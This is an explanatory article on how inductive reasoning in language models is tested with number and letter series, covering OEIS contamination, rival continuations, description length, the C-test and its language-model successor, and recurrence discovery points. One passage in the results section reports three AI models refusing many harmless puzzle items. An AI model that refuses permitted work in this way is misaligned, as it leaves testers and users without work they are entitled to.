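# Testing inductive reasoning in language models with number sequences and program synthesis: what the scores measure and where they mislead

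## What these tests ask a model to do

Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from particular cases. To test it in a language model, a program that continues text, researchers often use very small problems. They show the model the first few numbers of a sequence, or a few inputs with their outputs, and ask it to continue the pattern, state the rule, or write a computer program that implements the rule. Each number in a sequence is called a term. The terms in the prompt are the shown terms, and those the tester keeps back for scoring are the held-out terms. These problems are probably popular largely because they are easy to produce and a machine can mark the answers. It is less clear how strongly a right answer indicates induction.

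### Induction and deduction

*How to Get Better*, a study of how people learn to solve number series, includes the example item 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30. The rule alternates between adding one and multiplying by two, so the next number is 31. Computing terms from a given rule and starting number is deduction, and the terms are certain to be correct if the rule and the arithmetic are. A solver who sees only the seven numbers has to infer the rule from them, which is induction, and no amount of care makes the conclusion certain.

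Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, define inductive reasoning as moving from the particular to the general, and add that more than one answer may be correct. For the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, they accept both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ). These formulas agree at every whole number n, so they describe the same sequence. Ambiguity is a bigger problem when rules fit the terms shown but give different later terms. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, have one item that begins 1, 2, 4, 8 and another that begins 1, 2, 4, 7. A person who had seen only 1, 2, 4 could defend either continuation.

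### From intelligence tests to the OEIS

Starting in 1917, US Army psychologists gave recruits a test that included number patterns. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone later studied intelligence using letter series such as *abmcdmefmghm*, which continues *ijm*. Psychologists still use both kinds of series. In *Optimizing working memory assessment*, participants had five minutes for up to fifteen letter series and another five for number series such as 3, 10, 24, 45, 73, where the answer is 108.

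In 1963 Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky published a program that solved Thurstone's letter series, intended as a theory of how people solve them. Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino (1976), in *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory*, describe the later version of the program as four subroutines. It detects relations between letters (the same letter, the next in the alphabet, the one before), finds the interval at which the relations repeat, combines these into a description of the pattern, and uses it to extend the series. The last step is deduction, so a series item tests both induction and the application of a rule, and a wrong answer may come from either.

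Kotovsky and Simon also wrote every pattern in a fixed notation and found that people had more trouble with patterns that had longer notations. Holzman and his co-authors found the same in schoolchildren. The rank correlation between notation length and number of errors was 0.79 in one group and 0.77 in the other, compared with 0.80 for Kotovsky and Simon's high-school students. Holzman's experiment also showed that scores can improve without training. Children who practised the first two subroutines made 32% fewer errors on a second test, while untrained children made 13% fewer on a second test that used the same patterns with different letters.

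Many other programs followed. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about thirty that took intelligence tests. Very few could handle more than one kind of test, and in many the programmers had written part or most of the solution by hand. A high score from such a program is evidence about its programmers more than about any general ability. *Number Sequence Prediction Problems for Evaluating Computational Powers of Neural Networks* (2018) applied number series to neural networks, which learn from examples, but its experiments still used networks trained for the task. General-purpose language models largely avoid this problem because nobody built them to continue number series, but their training text may contain the test sequences.

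The risk is real because so many items come from one public source, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gauthier and Urban (2022) report in *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* that the OEIS had 351,663 entries in March 2022. The entries come from combinatorics, number theory, geometry and other fields, and each has an English description and a finite run of terms. This gives testers a free supply of rules with known continuations. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, describes integer sequences as a standard benchmark for language models and points out that the OEIS is heavily represented in their training text.

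### One sequence in four formats

According to the psychologist John Carroll, quoted in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017), a person taking an induction test has to discover the rule and then "demonstrate the discovery in some way". The tester sees only the demonstration, and the form it must take depends on the test format.

| Format | Instruction to the model | An answer that earns credit |
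|---|---|---|
| Next-term prediction | Give the next number after 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30. | 31 |
| Stating the rule | Say how the sequence continues. | Start at 2; add one, then double, and repeat. |
| Program synthesis | Write a function that returns the term at position n. | A short loop that alternates the two steps |
| Choosing test cases | Pick starting numbers, see what follows each, then state the rule. | Start at 5, see 6, 12, 13, and so on, then the rule |

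Next-term prediction is the easiest format to mark, but it reveals the least about what the model has understood. A model that answers 31 may have grasped the full rule, or it may have noticed only that every even number so far is followed by the next odd number. That observation doesn't include the doubling step, so it wouldn't help the model find the following term, 62.

A model's statement of the rule reveals more than a number alone, but someone has to judge the wording. For example, "it more than doubles at each step" is true of 2, 6, 14, 30, but the rule is to double and add 2. Even a correct statement doesn't establish that the model can apply the rule without mistakes, or that it used the rule to produce any number it also gave.

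A program settles the question of wording, since the tester can run it. For this sequence, with positions counted from zero, a correct answer in the language Python would be:

```
def term(n):
    x = 2
    for i in range(n):
        x = x + 1 if i % 2 == 0 else x * 2
    return x
```

Gauthier and Urban count a program as covering a sequence if it returns the right value at every listed position. The one-line function `return [2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30][n]` also does this for the terms shown. This lookup-table program stores the terms instead of computing them, and only held-out terms can distinguish it from the loop. Even when a program returns the right held-out terms, the model may have reproduced it from training data.

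When the model chooses its own test cases, the tester also gets a record of those choices. Suppose its guess is the "next odd number" pattern and it requests only the first number after 8, 20 and 46. The replies, 9, 21 and 47, all fit that guess and don't reveal the doubling. The tester can see each choice, but not the guess behind it unless they ask for it at every step.

### How a language model produces its answer

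A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few digits. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program then picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Temperature controls how a token is picked from the model's probabilities. If p is the model's probability for a token, sampling at temperature T uses p raised to the power 1/T, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that after the seven shown terms a model gives 31 a probability of 0.6, 60 a probability of 0.3 and 62 a probability of 0.1, and that each number is a single token. At temperature 1 it answers 31 six times in ten. At temperature 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most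 probable token approaches one, and by convention temperature 0 means always picking that token.

A rollout is one complete answer sampled from a model, along with any reasoning that precedes it. Ganeshan tested three models on 60 sequences at temperature 0, with one rollout per model for each sequence. This design takes little compute, but it scores each answer only as right or wrong. A model that gives the right number a probability of 0.99 gets the same mark as one that gives it 0.4 and spreads the rest thinly over other answers. Testers who sample many rollouts can report the share that is correct, or the chance that at least one of k is correct (pass@k), which is a much more lenient measure.

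Many current models write out intermediate work before they answer, which changes what they can compute. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) compares this written reasoning to the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A single pass through the network does a limited amount of computation, whereas a model that writes and then rereads its own text can in principle carry out any computation. With the example sequence, it can list the differences 1, 3, 1, 7, 1, 15, notice the ones, and then test doubling for the other steps. A model that must answer at once has to do all of that in the computation that produces its first token. Scores with and without written reasoning therefore measure different things, even on identical items. The written work is useful evidence of how a model reached 31, but it also consists of sampled tokens, and the procedure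 doesn't force the final number to follow from it.

### Simplicity in bits

When several rules fit a sequence, people tend to prefer the simple one. Description length measures simplicity as the number of bits needed to write a rule in a fixed code. Ganeshan's code covers recurrences, which are equations that relate each term to earlier terms. In the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, each term is the sum of the previous two. The code describes this sequence in 22 bits: 4 for the general form of the equation, 12 for its three coefficients and 6 for the two starting numbers. Listing the first 34 Fibonacci numbers takes 759 bits.

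A prior assigns each rule a plausibility before any terms are seen. Halving a rule's plausibility for each extra bit in its description gives one such prior, in which a rule of L bits has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. One argument for favouring short rules is that there are few of them, so it is less likely that one will fit the data by accident. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer.

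The prior depends on the code, though, and can be odd. Calculated the same way as Fibonacci, doubling from 1 (1, 2, 4, 8) takes 16 bits in Ganeshan's code and counting from 1 (1, 2, 3, 4) takes 24. Anyone who used that code as a prior and had seen only 1, 2 would have to consider doubling 2⁸ = 256 times as plausible as counting, which few people would accept.

Kolmogorov complexity drops the restriction to recurrences and allows any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x on a universal computer U is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

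K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

No algorithm can compute this number in general. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate, but one can never be sure of having found the shortest. Switching to another universal computer changes the value by at most a constant, which can be as large as the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This constant hardly matters for a very long sequence, but it can outweigh everything else when the sequence is only seven small numbers.

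Hernández-Orallo responds by using a language model as the computer and its probabilities as the code. A token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a one-in-two chance takes 1 bit and one with a 1-in-1,024 chance takes 10. A rule with a familiar English name gets a very short code. "The kings and queens of England" takes a few common words, and picking out one entry of the OEIS takes almost 20 bits. Hernández-Orallo accepts this because he regards retrieval from memory as a proper part of solving such a problem, while Ganeshan treats it as spoiling the measurement. They want to measure different abilities, and a tester has to choose which one to measure before a score can mean much.

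### From the expected answer to the inferred rule

A model that gives the expected answer may have inferred the rule, but the most obvious alternative is that it recalled the sequence. Ganeshan asked each model whether it recognised the sequence. Among sequences with a simple recurrence, Llama 3.3 70B correctly continued five of the six it reported recognising and none of the other fourteen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued four of the seven it did not report recognising, so recall does not explain every correct answer. These samples are small, and models' reports of what they recognise may be unreliable.

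A local pattern can also be enough, as with the even number and the odd one after it. Asking for a longer continuation gives some protection against this. Hernández-Orallo asks for five further terms and gives credit only if all five are right. This also reduces lucky guesses, which are a serious possibility when a sequence suggests only two or three candidates for the next number and the tester samples many rollouts.

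The prompt can also change what an item tests. If it includes a solved example with the same alternation of adding and doubling, or a heading such as "alternating operations", the model already has much of the rule and mainly needs to apply it. The item then measures mostly deduction, though the score sheet doesn't show the difference.

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. A model may find the intended rule but make an arithmetic mistake, or write "thirty-one" when the scoring script accepts only digits. It may also correctly apply a different rule that fits the given terms just as well.

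## Why a few terms do not fix the next one

Infinitely many rules fit any finite list of numbers but continue it differently. A tester who shows seven terms and hides the eighth therefore needs another basis for calling the eighth correct, usually their own sense of which rule is simplest. In a few tests, the designers try to make that sense explicit, and their attempts show how much the answer key depends on it.

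### A rule for every answer

Suppose f is a rule that gives the first k terms of a sequence. For any number d, define a second rule:

g(n) = f(n) + (d / k!) × (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − k)

Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. At each position from 1 to k, one of the brackets is zero, so g gives the same terms as f. At position k + 1, the brackets multiply to k!, so g's term is d larger than f's. Since d can be any number, every possible next term follows from some rule of this kind.

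The earlier example 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30 continues 31, 62 if the solver alternates adding one and doubling. Subtracting (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 7)/420 from that rule keeps the seven shown terms but makes the next two 19 and −34. No tester would expect 19, but a marker who rejects it can object only that the rule is contrived, not that it fails to fit. Showing an eighth term would eliminate this rule and leave infinitely many others, although those that remain tend to look stranger as the list grows.

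### 31 or 32

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 has two natural continuations, so it is harder to dismiss than an example built from a contrived polynomial. Doubling gives 32. The other continuation comes from placing n points on a circle, joining every pair with a straight line (a chord), and counting the largest number of regions into which the chords can cut the disc. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31.

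To derive the count, start with the empty disc, which is one region. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord that it crosses. There are C(n,2) chords, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Any four points produce exactly one crossing, so there are C(n,4) crossings, provided that no three chords meet at the same place. The total is

C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1

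which for six points is 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. If the points are evenly spaced, three chords do meet at the centre when n is 6, one region disappears, and the answer is 30.

| Rule | n = 1 to 5 | n = 6 | n = 7 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Regions, no three chords meeting | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 | 57 | 99 |
| Regions, evenly spaced points | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 30 | 57 | 88 |

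Doubling and the circle formula agree for exactly five terms because the formula equals the sum of the first five numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle, while doubling gives the sum of the whole row. The first five rows have at most five numbers each, so the two sums are equal. The sixth row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and leaving out its last number gives 31 instead of 32.

A solver can also reach 31 without geometry, by the school method of taking differences. The differences between the terms are 1, 2, 4, 8. Taking differences again gives 1, 2, 4, then 1, 2, and finally 1. If that last difference stays at 1, adding back up gives 31. An answer key that lists only 32 would mark this solver wrong even though it used a standard method correctly. If a model's sampled answers split between 31 and 32, its average score would also not show that both answers follow from good rules.

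### Grue and quus

Philosophers know the problem in a more general form. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983), based on lectures from 1953, discusses the invented predicate "grue". Things examined before some time t are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses give different predictions for the next emerald. Goodman concludes that it is pointless to say valid predictions are based on past regularities without saying which ones, because "you can find them anywhere". In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a pupil who has learned to add two does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and believes he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke developed this example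 in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) using "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. People who have never added numbers that large can't point to any past sum that shows they meant plus and not quus. Goodman's puzzle is about which rule the evidence supports, while Kripke's is about what makes it true that somebody was following one rule and not another. A tester of language models faces the first when writing the answer key and the second when inferring from a row of right answers which rule the model used.

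### Preferring the simplest rule

The standard solution is to prefer the simplest rule that fits. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to small networks that predict text. They trained the networks on strings that always obeyed two rules, for example that a string has equal numbers of a's and b's and that all the a's come first. Then they gave the networks a beginning such as *bbaab*, which already breaks the ordering rule but can still satisfy the counting rule. The training strings do not determine what should follow. Mészáros and colleagues argue that a rational predictor should extrapolate the simplest theory consistent with its training data. Their formal version uses a prior modelled on Ray Solomonoff's, which gives shorter programs more weight, and no algorithm can compute it exactly.

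The weakness of this repair, already visible in Ganeshan's code, is that simplicity depends on the language the rules are written in. As a recurrence, doubling needs only the previous term, while the circle rule needs the previous five: a(n) = 5a(n−1) − 10a(n−2) + 10a(n−3) − 5a(n−4) + a(n−5). So 32 is the simpler continuation in a language of recurrences, but 31 is simpler in a language of polynomials, because no polynomial keeps doubling forever. The complexity of "grue" also depends on the language. It looks complicated to us because its definition mentions a time, but a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (grue with green and blue swapped) would have to mention the same time to define "green".

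Similarly, a language that ranks as simple on linguists' standard scale of grammatical complexity can be hard for a neural network to learn. Mészáros and colleagues tested Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on six artificial languages ranked by this scale. The Transformers did best on the four more complex languages and struggled on the two simplest. Both of the simplest languages require telling whether a count is odd or even, which is difficult for Transformers.

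The usual defence is the invariance theorem, which limits how much Kolmogorov complexity can change from one universal computer to another. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every sequence x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This can be proved by putting a program that makes U simulate V in front of V's shortest program for x. The combined program runs on U, and c is the length of the simulation program.

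With only five small numbers, c can determine which continuation is simplest. Given any universal computer U, we can build another, V, that lists the circle numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57, ... if its program starts with 0, and runs the rest of the program on U if it starts with 1. V is also universal, and the shortest program for any sequence is at most one bit longer on V than on U. But on V the circle rule takes one bit and doubling takes at least two, so 31 is the simplest continuation. The same construction works for any rule that a program can produce. Nobody would choose V for a test, but the theorem does not rule it out.

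In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) describes a related problem with weighting tasks by 2⁻ᴷ. The invariance theorem makes K somewhat stable across reference machines when K is not very small, but the tasks with small K get the most weight. A tester can therefore get virtually any performance measure by choosing the right reference machine.

### The original C-test

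In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, which excludes items that have rival rules. Its items are letter series generated by programs for a minimal computer. An exhaustive search found the shortest program for each series. The difficulty of a series is its Kt complexity, named after Leonid Levin, which is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time.

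The series *a, d, g, j* has difficulty 9 and continues with *m*. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has difficulty 12. It interleaves a backward series (*a, z, y, x*) with one that skips every other letter (*a, c, e*), so it continues with *g*. Hernández-Orallo reports that in preliminary experiments, people's results correlated with the calculated difficulty and with their scores on an IQ test.

An item also had to be unquestionable, which means that no program of comparable length fits the shown letters and continues differently. The series *a, b, b, c, c* fails because two programs of similar length fit it. One writes the nth letter n times, so the next letter is *c*. The other writes *a* once and every later letter twice, so the next letter is *d*. The series *a, b, c, a* passes because every short program that fits it continues with *b*.

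Under this requirement, several rules may fit as long as they agree on the next term, and long rules such as the polynomial for 19 don't count. Many other tests lack this sensible standard, including the recent SuperARC, which Hernández-Orallo criticises for allowing rival continuations. But whether rules are of "comparable length" still depends on the language they are written in. The C-test's minimal computer had no built-in facts about the world, so a series based on the names of the months would have needed a very long program, however obvious it was to a person.

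### Measuring length with a language model

In 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a successor, C-test ONE, that uses a language model as the computer. A program is now an English phrase such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and running it means giving it to the model as a prompt. The cost of a phrase p is the sum of its tokens' costs in bits, computed after the model has read the shown terms x:

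c(p | x) = −Σ log₂ P(pᵢ | x, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁)

A phrase that the shown terms make likely is therefore cheap. The difficulty of an item is

Kt = min over p of [ c(p | x) + log₂ τ(p, x) ]

where p ranges over descriptions that lead the model to the right continuation, and τ is the number of tokens it generates in getting there. The logarithm comes from Levin's universal search, a procedure that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. It finds a program of length ℓ and running time τ within about 2^ℓ × τ steps, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. One more bit of difficulty thus means twice as much searching.

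Language models also write the items. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, invents a rule on a given theme, and separate runs of the same model apply it. An item is valid if those runs give the same result. The model then writes other wordings of the rule and, for each of several prefix lengths, up to six rival rules. Each rival must reproduce the shown terms and then differ from the intended sequence. The pipeline also adds some mechanical rivals, such as repeating the shown terms from the beginning.

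A reference model then computes how many bits it needs to encode each wording and each rival. Three open-weight models took this role, mainly Qwen3-14B. The item is unquestionable at a given length if every rival needs over δ bits more than the correct wording that needs the fewest. The tolerance δ is the number of bits needed for the shortest exception clause that the reference model can express, which is 20.6 for Qwen3-14B. This rules out the equivalents of grue, such as "the odd numbers, except the eighth", because adding the exception uses up the whole tolerance. For this comparison, Hernández-Orallo counts the bits without showing the model the terms. If the model could see them, "repeat the input" would need almost no bits, and every item would be questionable.

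A reference model with more knowledge gives more rules short descriptions, including rival rules. The circle numbers are an OEIS entry, and naming it would take almost 20 bits by the earlier estimate. A reference model that could recall entries by name might therefore keep 31 within the tolerance of 32, while a minimal computer would probably exclude it.

One of the items shows how quickly rivals accumulate. Its terms are chemical symbols followed by the meaningless words "pct fat", and the first five elements have atomic numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The rule keeps two numbers, which start at 1 and 3. At each step it prints the smaller one and replaces it with its double, modulo 118 (the number of known elements), so the next number is 8. The composer found several other readings of the first five terms:

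| Rival reading of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | Next number |
|---|---|
| Divisors of 12 | 12 |
| Divisors of 36 | 9 |
| Whole numbers not divisible by 5 | 7 |
| Whole numbers ordered by Euler's totient, a function from number theory | 5 |

Eight rivals fell within the tolerance at five terms, including these four. Three mechanical rivals were still within it at 13 terms, and the item did not pass until it had 60. Hernández-Orallo thinks 27 terms would probably have been enough, but the composer had written no rivals for that length.

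In the last step, certification, the reference model reads the shown terms together with a description and has to produce up to 20 further terms. The description can be empty, a short hint or the full rule, and the difficulty is the lowest total in bits among the descriptions that work. On the item with the chemical symbols, Qwen3-14B failed with no description and with every hint tested. It succeeded with the full algorithm, which takes 187.4 bits, after generating 10,464 tokens. Those tokens add 13.4 bits, for a total of about 201. This total is an upper bound, because an untested description with a lower total may exist.

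### Results for twelve models

Of 151 items, 107 were valid. Under Qwen3-14B, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 were also certified. Twelve models then took the test, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with three attempts at each item. Accuracy fell steadily with difficulty:

| Difficulty in bits | Certified items | All twelve models | Six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
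| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and accuracy was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Each model's ability score, measured in bits, is the difficulty at which its fitted accuracy curve falls to 50%. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates general ability from many benchmarks. For those ten, the rank correlation between ability score and the index was +0.76.

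The first correlation is good evidence that rules with longer descriptions are harder to infer, but weaker evidence for Levin's formula in particular. The number of characters in the composer's original rule and the cost of the shown terms alone each have a correlation of −0.68 with accuracy, and dropping the running time from the formula changes the result by only 0.01. When Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is the reference, Levin's measure correlates much more strongly than character count (−0.72 against −0.36), so the theory may contribute more than the main comparison suggests. The +0.76 correlation with the Epoch index is based on ten models. Almost any test on which strong models beat weak ones would correlate with such an index, so this result can't establish that the test measures induction.

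Some of the failures are missing answers rather than failures of induction. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens before answering in 73 of its 213 replies to the unquestionable items. Three Anthropic models refused so many items that Hernández-Orallo switched to versions that pass refused requests to another model. Excluding the non-answers that remained with those versions did not change the −0.79.

He also presents the test as a way for a weak model to set problems that the strongest models can't solve. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten items above 190 bits in more than half of its attempts. With so few items, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 3% to 56%, so it is uncertain how far the test exceeds the strongest models' abilities.

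### Correct, or simple for one model?

An obvious objection to C-test ONE is that it defines the correct answer as one that is simple for its reference model. Simplicity and correctness can differ, as they do on an actual item that interleaves Michelin star levels, basic tastes and days of the week. Its 13 shown terms include *sweet*, *sour*, *salty* and *bitter*, and the expected next term is *umami*. Only 14 of 36 attempts were right, and the most common wrong answer went back to *sweet*, as if there were four basic tastes.

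The item passed because its shortest rival description took 165.0 bits, above the limit of 152.1. But the composer's rivals may not be worded as briefly as possible. The shortest correct description takes 131.5 bits, and inserting "four" before "basic tastes" would probably add only a few more. For comparison, "5 basic tastes" took less than one bit more than "basic tastes" under Qwen3-14B. A four-taste rule may well fall within the limit, so a model that answers *sweet* may have inferred the pattern perfectly but counted four tastes. Hernández-Orallo mentions another certified item whose short prefix has a simpler reading as a nursery rhyme. He found that using only four of the six composed rivals would not have changed any verdict under Qwen3-14B, which suggests that there are enough rivals but doesn't show that they are worded briefly enough.

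In reply to the general objection, he accepts that the measure is relative. Every version of Kolmogorov complexity depends on a machine, and he considers a model trained on human text a more meaningful choice than an arbitrary minimal computer. If the model lacks some knowledge, a description has to supply it, and the measure is designed to count the extra bits. He also argues that the choice of reference model makes little practical difference. The twelve examinees rank in nearly the same order under all three reference models, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

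He also checked for favouritism by giving 28 items to both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning. Each model's own difficulty values correlated better with its successes and failures than the other model's values did, by 0.18 and 0.07. The two sets of values matched the twelve examinees' results about equally well. He therefore never scores a reference model on a test it helped to build.

This is good evidence that the ranking of models is not arbitrary, but much weaker evidence that the answer key is right, because the key comes from the composer's rule and stays the same whichever reference model is used. All three reference models also learned from human text, and two belong to the same family, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between very different machines would be.

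Even these three reference models can give very different difficulties for a single item. The sequence *yra1, yra2, hcr3* spells each month name backwards, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's number. Its difficulty is 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning. The choice of reference model can also change whether an item counts as having one defensible answer. The item with the five tastes passed at 13 terms under both Qwen models, but under Phi-4-reasoning it still had rivals within tolerance at that length and did not pass until 47 terms.

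## How many terms a rule needs

A tester can rule out many rival rules by showing more terms. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, both 31 and 32 are defensible, but showing the sixth term decides between them. With very few terms, an item mainly tests which rules the solver finds plausible beforehand. As the tester shows more, fewer rules fit, and the item increasingly tests whether the solver can find one that fits every term. For recurrences, a tester can calculate roughly how many terms are needed to narrow down the rule.

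### Finding a recurrence term by term

Ganeshan makes the calculation with a program that searches for recurrences of the form

p₀(n)a(n) + p₁(n)a(n+1) + … + pᵣ(n)a(n+r) = 0

Each p is a polynomial in n with whole-number coefficients. The order r is the number of earlier terms that determine the next one, and the degree d is the highest power of n in the polynomials. The Fibonacci sequence has order 2 and degree 0. The factorials 1, 2, 6, 24 have order 1 and degree 1, since the nth term is n times the previous one.

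The program reads one term at a time and, after each, compares two descriptions of the terms so far. The first lists the terms. The second is a two-part code, which gives a rule and then any corrections the rule needs. The program accepts only rules that fit every term exactly, so there are no corrections and only the rule takes up bits. The program picks the shorter description, following the minimum description length (MDL) principle. The discovery point is the number of terms at which a recurrence first gives a shorter description than the list.

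To find the coefficients, the program solves simple equations. For a rule of Fibonacci's type, it needs numbers c₀, c₁ and c₂ such that c₀a(n) + c₁a(n+1) + c₂a(n+2) = 0 for every three consecutive terms. The first four terms give two equations:

- 0, 1, 1 gives c₁ + c₂ = 0
- 1, 1, 2 gives c₀ + c₁ + 2c₂ = 0

The solution is 1, 1, −1 or a multiple of it, which is the Fibonacci rule. But two equations with three unknowns always have a solution, so any four numbers would have produced some equation of this kind. The evidence for the rule comes from the next terms, 3, 5 and 8, which add three equations that the same coefficients must satisfy. An arbitrary list of numbers would almost certainly fail to satisfy them.

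In general there are (r+1)(d+1) unknown coefficients, and n terms give n − r equations. Ganeshan requires s more equations than unknowns as a safety margin, with s = 2. The smallest sufficient number of terms is therefore

n = (r + 1)(d + 1) + s + r

For Fibonacci this is 3 × 1 + 2 + 2 = 7. In Ganeshan's code, listing seven terms takes 41 bits, while the recurrence takes 22. The recurrence is already shorter at five terms, where the list takes 25 bits, so the safety margin delays discovery here, not the recurrence's length. Below five terms the list is shorter, which is a problem for any test that scores rules by compression.

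Ganeshan ran the program on 61 well-known sequences with 34 terms each. It found a recurrence for 46, and the other 15 provably have none. The formula predicted the discovery point exactly for 41 of the 46 and missed by one term for the other five. The point at which a recurrence becomes shorter than the list never matched the discovery point.

This success is largely to be expected, because the formula mostly restates the program's requirement of two spare equations before it can accept a recurrence. The experiment's new finding is that cost caused no further delay in any of the 46 cases. The formula also needs r and d, which a solver doesn't know in advance but a tester who starts from a known recurrence does. Ganeshan recommends that benchmarks report both.

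### Whether large numbers help

Larger terms take more bits to list, so Ganeshan tested whether a rule then needs fewer terms by multiplying the Fibonacci sequence by factors of up to a trillion. The discovery point stayed at seven. The list grew from 759 to 3,377 bits, but the recurrence has to include its starting terms, so it grew in nearly the same proportion, from 22 to 98 bits. Multiplying every term by the same factor also leaves the equations for the coefficients unchanged. The factorials, the Fibonacci numbers and the counting numbers all have a discovery point of seven, although they grow at very different rates.

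A different method can use the extra information in large terms to find a recurrence from fewer of them. Kauers and Koutschan (2022), in *Guessing with Little Data*, look for recurrences with small coefficients when several fit the terms. The recurrence for 1, 2, 4, 9, 23, 65 has order 2 and degree 1, so Ganeshan's formula requires ten terms, but their method finds it from these six. On about 6,700 OEIS sequences, it needed on average 61.2% of the terms that ordinary linear algebra needed.

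They also give an extreme example, the central Delannoy numbers, which begin 1, 3, 13, 63, 321. They listed every recurrence of order 2 and degree 1 with coefficients between −9 and 9 and starting numbers from 0 to 9, about 4.7 billion candidates in all. After they removed unsuitable ones, such as those that produce fractions, 3,056 candidates had the value 321 at position 4. Only one had the value 265,729 at position 8, so that single large term is enough to identify the rule under these restrictions.

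So the formula, and the fact that it doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, come from Ganeshan's method rather than from the sequences. A solver that expects small coefficients needs less evidence than one with no expectations. Language models surely have expectations about number sequences too, but nobody has stated them as a range of coefficients. Seven terms is therefore not a minimum for a model that continues the Fibonacci sequence correctly.

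### Openings that fit the wrong rule

Ganeshan calls the first terms of a sequence a deceptive prefix when they fit a simpler rule than the one that governs the whole sequence. The circle numbers from the previous section begin with a deceptive prefix. Doubling has order 1 and degree 0, so by the formula it needs exactly five terms. The program would therefore accept doubling after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and have to drop it when the next term is 31. The circle rule, written as a recurrence on the previous five terms, needs 13 terms.

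To study such openings, Ganeshan built sequences that contain them. He writes 01 several times, adds a 0, and repeats the whole block. With three copies of 01, the block is 0101010 and the sequence begins

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, …

After seven terms, the program accepts the rule that 0 and 1 alternate. The eighth term breaks that rule, and the program has no recurrence to replace it until the 17th term, when it finds that the sequence repeats every seven terms. For a repeating block of length p, the program rejects the alternating rule at term p + 1 and finds the true rule at term 2p + 3.

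Longer blocks can mislead a tester. If p is 15, the first 15 terms all alternate. A solver who sees seven of them and assumes alternation will get the next eight right, and so would earn full marks for the wrong rule on a test with eight held-out terms.

The program replaced one recurrence with another for only two of the 61 well-known sequences, the cubes and the square pyramidal numbers. Replacements were more common in a sample of 20,000 OEIS sequences, where the program used 30 terms of each. It ended with a recurrence for 2,780 sequences, and for 315 of these (11.3%) it had replaced an earlier one. The formula predicted the discovery point exactly for 91.9% of the sequences with no replacement and for none of the 315. A test built only from famous sequences would therefore understate the risk of guessing early.

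### Recurrences that fail later

Another 1,887 of the OEIS sequences fitted a recurrence with fewer terms but none with 30. Some might have a recurrence that takes more than 30 terms to find, so Ganeshan repeated the search with every term in the database.

| Result with all available terms | Sequences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence found | 29 | 1.54% |
| None found, at least 40 terms available | 1,698 | 89.98% |
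| None found, fewer than 40 terms available | 160 | 8.48% |

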